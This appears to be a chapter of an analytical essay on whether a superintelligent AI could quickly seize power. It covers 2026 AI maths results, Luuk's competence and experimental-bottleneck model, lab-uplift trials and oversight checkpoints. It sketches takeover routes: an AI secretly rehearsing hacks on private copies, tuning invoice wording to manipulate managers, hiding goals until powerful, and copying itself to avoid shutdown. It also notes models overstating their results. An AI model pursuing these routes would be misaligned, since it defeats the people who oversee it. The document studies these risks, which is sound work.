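### The mathematics of autumn 2026

AIs have now found things that experts had missed in mathematics and computer science, which strengthens the argument about unforeseen moves. In June 2026 the best AI solved six of ten new research problems in a test described in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). Four months later AI was producing results that many mathematicians would have been proud of.

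On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. It solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

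Later that month, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each puzzle has a number of yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each of which involves three of the choices. The task is to find out whether any combination of choices meets all the conditions. With n choices there are 2^n combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work of checking them all. Cleverer methods reduce the work, but the hypothesis said that the hardest puzzles would always take time that grows at least as fast as

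2^(cn), for some fixed number c greater than zero

The refutation is a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its version on October 26. Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and says an internal Claude model found the core of the method on October 16 without human input.

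This discovery resembles what the argument predicts. Many researchers had built on the assumption that no such method existed, and they would have doubted anyone who merely claimed to have one. But humans could understand the method, so it is new only in the weak sense. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

A result like this may also have little practical use at first. For example, a method that took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would refute the hypothesis, but it would still need about 10^30 steps for a puzzle with 1,000 choices. A misaligned AI that made such a discovery also might not be able to keep it secret for long. Two companies' models found methods no more than weeks apart, so another AI could well discover what the first one hid.

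### A test of inventing training methods

Invention could matter most in AI research, where an AI that found better ways to train AIs might use them to become more capable. Epoch AI tested this ability in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, the models' methods would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2.

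Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method. This is worse than one would expect from the mathematics, but the results are more consistent than they look. OpenAI's model tried thousands of problems, and the manuscripts came from those where it made progress, whereas Epoch set only one problem. If each model had a one-in-eleven chance of solving a problem of this kind, both would fail about 83% of the time. Epoch also chose a method that had worked, and most human researchers with the same budget would probably also have failed to match it.

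If any of a thousand discoveries would give a misaligned AI a decisive advantage, it could try for them all and use whichever one it made. But a success rate of one in eleven across a wide range of problems is much less useful if the AI needs one particular discovery, such as a way to run ten times as many copies on the same chips.

Both models' reports overstated their results. In mathematics, a program can catch this kind of mistake. About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026). An AI working in secret in a less exact field would have no such check.

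### Which inventions can an AI test?

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because AI can check a proof quickly and a failed attempt uses only some computing power. OpenAI's model could fail on more than 3,000 problems without making the next one any harder. Someone who failed that often at overthrowing a government would be imprisoned long before making thousands of attempts.

Even in mathematics, checking is slow when people have to do it. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) gave roughly 30 expert referees a week to judge five AI systems' answers to ten problems. Human review also slows programming. A study listed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) found that AI agents write more code without producing more finished software, because people have to review all of it.

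The ways of gaining power differ a great deal in how easily an AI could test a new idea.

| Goal | A possible test | What a failed test costs |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into common software | Attack a private copy of it | Some computing |
| Making money in markets | Place small bets | A small loss |
| Persuading ordinary people | Try different wordings in everyday conversations | Usually nothing |
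| Winning over a general for a coup | Approach the general | Possibly the whole plan |

The ability to invent new methods therefore seems most likely to carry over to hacking, because an AI can test an attack on its own copy of a program any number of times and see whether it works. The real network may differ from the copy, as the attackers found when they tried to exploit the PHP flaws, but the AI can learn most of what it needs before anyone notices.

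Markets also give clear feedback, but successful trading can use up the opportunities for profit. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the founder of a forecasting company said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. He didn't expect it to repeat that growth, because it had already taken most of the easy profits and competitors with similar AIs had arrived. An AI might become rich this way, but it would need other sources of money to become as rich as a state.

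Persuasion falls somewhere in between. The bookkeeping AI could vary the wording of genuine invoices and see which versions managers approve fastest. This wouldn't look suspicious, and after a few thousand invoices the AI might have learned something about managers that no psychologist has written down. But it would have less reason to trust what it had learned when it asked for something illegal, because people who approve a routine payment without thinking may become careful when they see a risk to themselves.

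An AI may have no safe way to rehearse a coup or a political movement. It could simulate the people involved, but the simulation would rely on the same model of human behaviour that the AI needed to test. It could also practise in a company or a town council, but what worked there might not work in a national government. New physical technologies also require experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is.

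A new method is most surprising the first time an AI uses it, which is also when the AI knows least about whether it will work. Rehearsals would make success more likely, but each one would give people a chance to see the method and prepare for it.

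## What intelligence cannot do without knowledge and access

Slow tests are one reason a more intelligent AI might not achieve its goals. Some critics go further and argue that greater intelligence changes little by itself, because what an AI can do depends mainly on its knowledge and access.

### Intelligence and power

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the focus should be on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools allow them to alter the planet's climate. In a sense, they are already superintelligent compared with people who had no technology.

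Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, whose gains are shared by the people who use it. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI, and they base their predictions about persuasion and forecasting on this view. In the few tasks where people are too slow, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, they build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and stay in charge of the whole task.

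Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely. They want to prevent loss of control by keeping capable systems from acquiring power. People who fear superintelligence tend to doubt this is possible and focus on giving powerful systems the right goals.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from forecasters who expect much faster progress, argues that superintelligence is clear enough to discuss. It borrows a joke from Garfinkel and colleagues (2017), who used the usual arguments against superintelligence to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define, since it isn't obvious whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a human. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer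 than a tree shrew.

The Mozart joke is a good reply to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but it doesn't show that intelligence alone is enough to gain power. Mozart also had teachers, instruments and patrons.

The claim that people share AI's gains assumes that the AI is on their side. An accountant with a loyal AI could check every payment a company makes, but if the AI is stealing the money, its skill doesn't help the accountant. The company could bring in a different AI, but that one would have to be trustworthy and about as capable as the first.

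### Three ingredients of competence

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turns the case against intelligence into a formal model. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, separates three things an agent needs:

- **Intelligence** is skill at picking ideas that turn out to be right. To compare two systems, Luuk would give them the same knowledge and computing budget, ask each for a ranked list of hypotheses, and count how many pass an agreed test, with more weight on those near the top.
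- **Knowledge** is the set of tested facts the system can reach without running experiments or widening its permissions.
- **Access**, which Luuk calls control, is what the system is able and permitted to do.

Luuk thinks Archimedes was probably as intelligent as Gauss or Einstein, but Archimedes lacked the knowledge to discover relativity. He had no algebraic notation, no calculus, and none of the measurements of light that Einstein's theory had to explain. Access can also be almost enough by itself to do great harm, as when a ruler of ordinary ability inherits an autocratic state.

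Luuk scores each ingredient from 0 to 1 and combines them as follows:

competence = IKC + KC + C

I stands for intelligence, K for knowledge and C for access. IKC covers what an agent achieves by making discoveries, KC covers what it achieves by following known procedures, and C covers what it can do with access alone. All three terms include C, so they are all zero when the agent has no access.

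Suppose an AI has half the relevant knowledge (K = 0.5) and a tenth of the possible access (C = 0.1). Its competence is 0.15 with no intelligence and 0.20 with maximum intelligence. With no intelligence but twice the access, its competence would be 0.30.

Access increases competence far more than intelligence does here, but the formula guarantees that. However much knowledge and access an agent has, raising its intelligence from zero to the maximum cannot increase its competence by more than half. Luuk describes the sum as an accounting device rather than a calibrated law, so the result is not a finding about AI. The calculation also holds access fixed while intelligence rises, but a more intelligent AI might be able to get itself more access.

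### The chain to a fast catastrophe

Luuk then sets out conditions that would together be enough for a superintelligence to cause a catastrophe quickly, meaning within minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. Somebody creates a superintelligent agent.
2. The agent either already knows enough to carry out its plan or lacks something it needs.
3. If it lacks something, it learns it quickly.
4. It quickly turns its knowledge into access to something that could do catastrophic harm.
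5. Its knowledge and access together make it able to cause the catastrophe reliably.
6. It promptly does so.

Luuk takes the last condition for granted, much as an argument about misaligned AI does, and looks for weak links earlier in the chain. An agent typically gets through the chain by one of three routes. In the first, a dangerous system, such as a weapon, already exists behind a flimsy permission barrier. In the second, the whole plan is digital, so the agent can learn what it needs at computer speed. In the third, the agent has to develop a new physical technology, which Luuk thinks usually takes months or years.

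The conditions are enough for a fast catastrophe, but a slow one could happen without them. An AI willing to wait for a political crisis can also wait for an experiment. The delay protects people only if they notice what is going on and use the time to stop it.

### How much good choices save

To measure what intelligence adds, Luuk imagines two agents choosing ideas to test from the same pool. A fraction r of the ideas are good. An agent's intelligence, b, is the probability that it goes straight to the best idea available. Otherwise it picks at random, and then it finds a good idea with probability r. Each test therefore succeeds with probability b + (1 − b)r. Dividing this probability for the cleverer agent by the same probability for the other agent gives

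speed-up = (b₁ + (1 − b₁)r) ÷ (b₂ + (1 − b₂)r)

where b₁ is the intelligence of the cleverer agent and b₂ that of the other. The speed-up is how many times sooner the cleverer agent can expect its next success. Luuk uses 0.9 for a superintelligent agent and 0.1 for an ordinary one. If a project needs 100 successes and each agent runs one test a day, the results are:

| Share of ideas that are good | Superintelligent agent | Ordinary agent | Speed-up |
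|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 days | 182 days | 1.7 times |
| 5% | 110 days | 690 days | 6.2 times |
| 0.1% | 111 days | 991 days | 8.9 times |

When half of the ideas are good, an ordinary agent soon finds one, so intelligence saves little time. The speed-up grows as good ideas become rarer, but it can never exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or nine times. Even an agent that always chose correctly would need 100 days. This limit, set by the time that real tests take, is called the experimental bottleneck.

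Luuk checked the formula with simulations of a more complicated search. There were 100 real ideas and 900 useless ones, and the agents knew ten of the real ones at the start. Agents could test some ideas only after confirming others, and the value of an idea depended on which others they had adopted. A test took one unit of time in the digital setting and 100 units in the physical one. In some versions, permission barriers slowed tests of ten of the ideas that most others depended on, by a factor of 20 in the digital setting and five in the physical one.

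The table gives the average time the agents took to make every discovery open to them.

| Setting | Ordinary agent (b = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (b = 0.9) | Perfect chooser (b = 1) | Superintelligent agent's speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 times |
| Digital with barriers | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 times |
| Physical with barriers | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 times |

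Even the perfect chooser needed 902 units in the physical setting, against 9.4 in the digital one. Most of this gap comes from Luuk's decision to make physical tests 100 times slower, so the gap illustrates the bottleneck but isn't evidence of how long real tests take.

A ninefold speed-up could also matter a great deal. If one unit is an hour, a physical test takes about four days, and the ordinary agent needs a year to finish while the superintelligent one needs 41 days. A government that takes six months to respond would respond in time only to the ordinary agent.

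In the digital setting, the barriers cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary agent from 8.6 to 2.8 times, so it still finished in about a third of the time. Luuk concludes that barriers hold back the cleverest agents disproportionately, because those agents spend so little time on anything else. This is true of the ratio, but the superintelligent agent lost less time in absolute terms. The barriers added about 41 units to its time and 56 to the ordinary agent's.

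### What the model leaves out

The ceiling of nine follows from how Luuk defines and scores intelligence. If the ordinary agent had scored 0.01, the ceiling would have been 90. Nobody has measured b for a person or an AI, so we can't tell from either figure how much faster a real superintelligence would be. Luuk also simulated much weaker agents. In the physical setting without barriers, the superintelligent agent was 82 times as fast as the weakest one, which chose almost entirely at random.

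All the agents also choose from the same list. However clever an agent is, it can't think of an idea that isn't on the list, and in each setting the agents end up with roughly the same number of discoveries. The model therefore doesn't cover an AI that invents something humans couldn't imagine, as a lion couldn't imagine a rifle.

Luuk calls the fixed test time "the model's strongest structural commitment". A cleverer agent might design an experiment that settles ten questions at once, replace a slow measurement with a quick one, or work out the answer from theory. Luuk replies that researchers would first have to validate a new kind of test, which also takes time. Luuk concedes that later tests could then be much faster, and that the simulation ignores this.

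OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio tested this kind of improvement by having GPT-5 make a standard laboratory procedure for copying DNA more efficient. The model proposed changes, analysed the results and proposed more, and over several rounds it introduced a new mechanism. An AI can therefore improve the methods that experimenters use, though GPT-5 needed real experiments to find out whether its ideas worked.

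A large budget can also make up for poor choices by paying for many tests at once. Suppose 5% of ideas are good and the ordinary agent has 20 laboratories that choose independently. At least one will succeed on about 96% of days. If each discovery depends on the one before, the agent will make 100 discoveries in about 105 days, slightly sooner than a superintelligent agent with one laboratory. If the discoveries don't depend on one another, a superintelligent agent with 20 laboratories could make all 100 in under six days.

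Luuk answers that many discoveries build on earlier ones, and that extra laboratories don't make a slow test shorter. An AI would also need money and permission to run so many tests, so it would need more access. This answer is good if nobody trusts the AI with a laboratory, but weaker if a drug company has already put it in charge of twenty laboratories.

### Research and weapons

Sceptics of a rapid AI takeover point to how long new weapons take to develop. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Projects like these need precision machinery, special materials, repeated testing, and skills that people learn only by doing the work. On this view, an AI couldn't get strangers it hired online to build a revolutionary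 weapons factory within a few months, however good its instructions were.

Much of that time goes to things an AI might avoid. Military projects wait for budgets and contracts, and drug companies spend years making sure a medicine is safe. An AI developing a weapon wouldn't care about its victims' safety, but it would care whether the weapon worked. It might care about this more than an army does, because a failed attack would reveal its intentions.

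The sceptics also doubt that more researchers, human or artificial, would speed up science much. The number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, and it isn't clear that progress has become faster. However, articles are a poor measure of effort, and today's problems may be harder. Scientists also often make the same breakthrough independently at about the same time, which suggests that discoveries depend more on earlier ideas being in place than on one exceptional mind. But a society of AIs could develop those earlier ideas faster too, at least where they don't have to wait for experiments.

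One defender of the takeover scenarios compares a superintelligence to a speedrunner, someone who tries to finish a video game as fast as possible. Speedrunners are usually much faster than good players, even when they don't exploit faults in the game. Perhaps an AI that really understood engineering could build a new technology with far fewer trials than people need. It could also search many possible technologies for one where reasoning can replace most of the experiments, and a single such technology might be enough.

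Speedrunners are fast largely because they have played the same game many times, so their speed is better evidence that rehearsal helps than that it can be skipped. The defender expects the step from human-level AI to swarms of microscopic robots to take between a day and five years, a range that would include most sceptics' estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, which mastered its games within hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely put them on busy roads until they were reliable. The AI Futures Project responds that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It argues that the cars were slow to learn because AI needed much more data than people do, and that a future AI might need less than people. Such an AI might also learn about society from the few hundred million conversations that ChatGPT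 has every day.

This is a good reason to expect an AI to need fewer tests, but not to expect each test to be quicker. If cells take a week to grow, even an experimenter who learns everything possible from one batch has to wait a week for that batch. How much time an AI could save therefore depends on whether the technology it wants requires thousands of short trials or a few long ones.

### Novices in a laboratory

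Knowing what to do is also different from being able to do it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how far AI advice can replace laboratory skill. They randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters that block dangerous biology.

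The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. They worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to ask for.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6%). Experts and superforecasters had expected 27% with AI and 12% without. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69%, compared with 55% of the internet group), but even this difference could be due to chance.

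AI helped people get started. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, because they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and novices may not have been able to spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells may teach things that are hard to put into words.

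So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining the results from all the tasks, they estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore counts against a very large benefit from the AI of mid-2025 but is consistent with a moderate one.

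Novices do much better with AI when they can do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people without a biology background worked on written questions and programming problems in biology. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The contrast fits the view that knowledge is easier to pass on than practical skill, though the two experiments also differed in their tasks and participants.

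The laboratory trial tests only one kind of danger. One of its co-authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that it doesn't show what AI could do for teams of experts. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, so its results were already dated when it ended. The participants also may not have got the best out of the models they had. For example, two in five people in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

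A misaligned AI could also hire experienced technicians instead of relying on novices. They would recognise a bad instruction and know how to keep cells alive. But to get their help with something dangerous, the AI would have to deceive them or win them over, and they would be harder to deceive than novices because they are more likely to understand what they are making.

### Getting access

An AI could avoid much of this if it got control of weapons, laboratories or money that people already have. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations would rarely let an unsafe system get that control. They argue that an AI has to prove reliable in less important decisions before a company trusts it with important ones. For example, if a robot told to buy paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owners will shut it down long before they consider letting it run a factory.

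This would catch an AI that misunderstands its instructions or can't control itself, but would work less well against one that behaves properly until it has enough power to do as it likes. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, since developers can look inside a system and use other AIs to detect lies. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, but doubts they would work against a far more capable AI.

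Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system's access may not stay as limited as it was at the start, because operators may expand its role. Its practical influence can also exceed its formal authority. Suppose the bookkeeping AI may only recommend payments, and a manager has to approve them. If the manager has 400 recommendations to approve before lunch and trusts the AI because it is nearly always right, the AI in effect decides which payments the company makes.

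The most general argument that people can withhold access concerns checkpoints. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it from statements by critics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker:

1. A superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints before it could threaten humanity.
2. At these checkpoints, people decide whether to build it, whether to give up control of the resources it runs on, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down if it becomes dangerous.
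3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. People can therefore prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

Suppose people have already built the AI, and each of the other four checkpoints has an even chance of stopping it. If the chances are independent, the AI gets past all four only one time in sixteen. But they may not be independent, because if the AI hides its goals well, people could miss the danger at every checkpoint.

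Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists would stop it. It could make money on financial markets, win people over, and hack into military networks, so it wouldn't need anyone to give it access to weapons. It could also store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to shut it down, or make itself too useful to turn off.

They are more hopeful about the decision of whether to build a superintelligence at all. But developers would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and their competitors would have to hold back too. When the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading developer joined.

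The reply about the later checkpoints depends heavily on what "superintelligence" means. An AI that is by definition far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking will probably find a way to get access, but this reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that is only as good as a skilled person, or somewhat better. Luuk makes a similar objection to the assumption that every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence could exploit in time. Whether a particular system has such a flaw, and whether the AI could use it before anyone reacted, depends on how people built that system.

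Luuk recommends barriers that no single conversation can remove, such as approval by several people, or by someone holding a physical key. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one manager to approve a false payment, and a more capable AI has a 50% chance. If the company requires two independent approvals, their chances fall to 1% and 25%. The second approval makes the company safer from both, but the more capable AI goes from being five times as likely to succeed as the other to 25 times as likely. In Luuk's simulations, every agent gets through a barrier after the same delay, so being more capable doesn't help an agent get past it. But when an AI has to persuade or outwit people, stronger barriers can increase the more capable AI's relative advantage.
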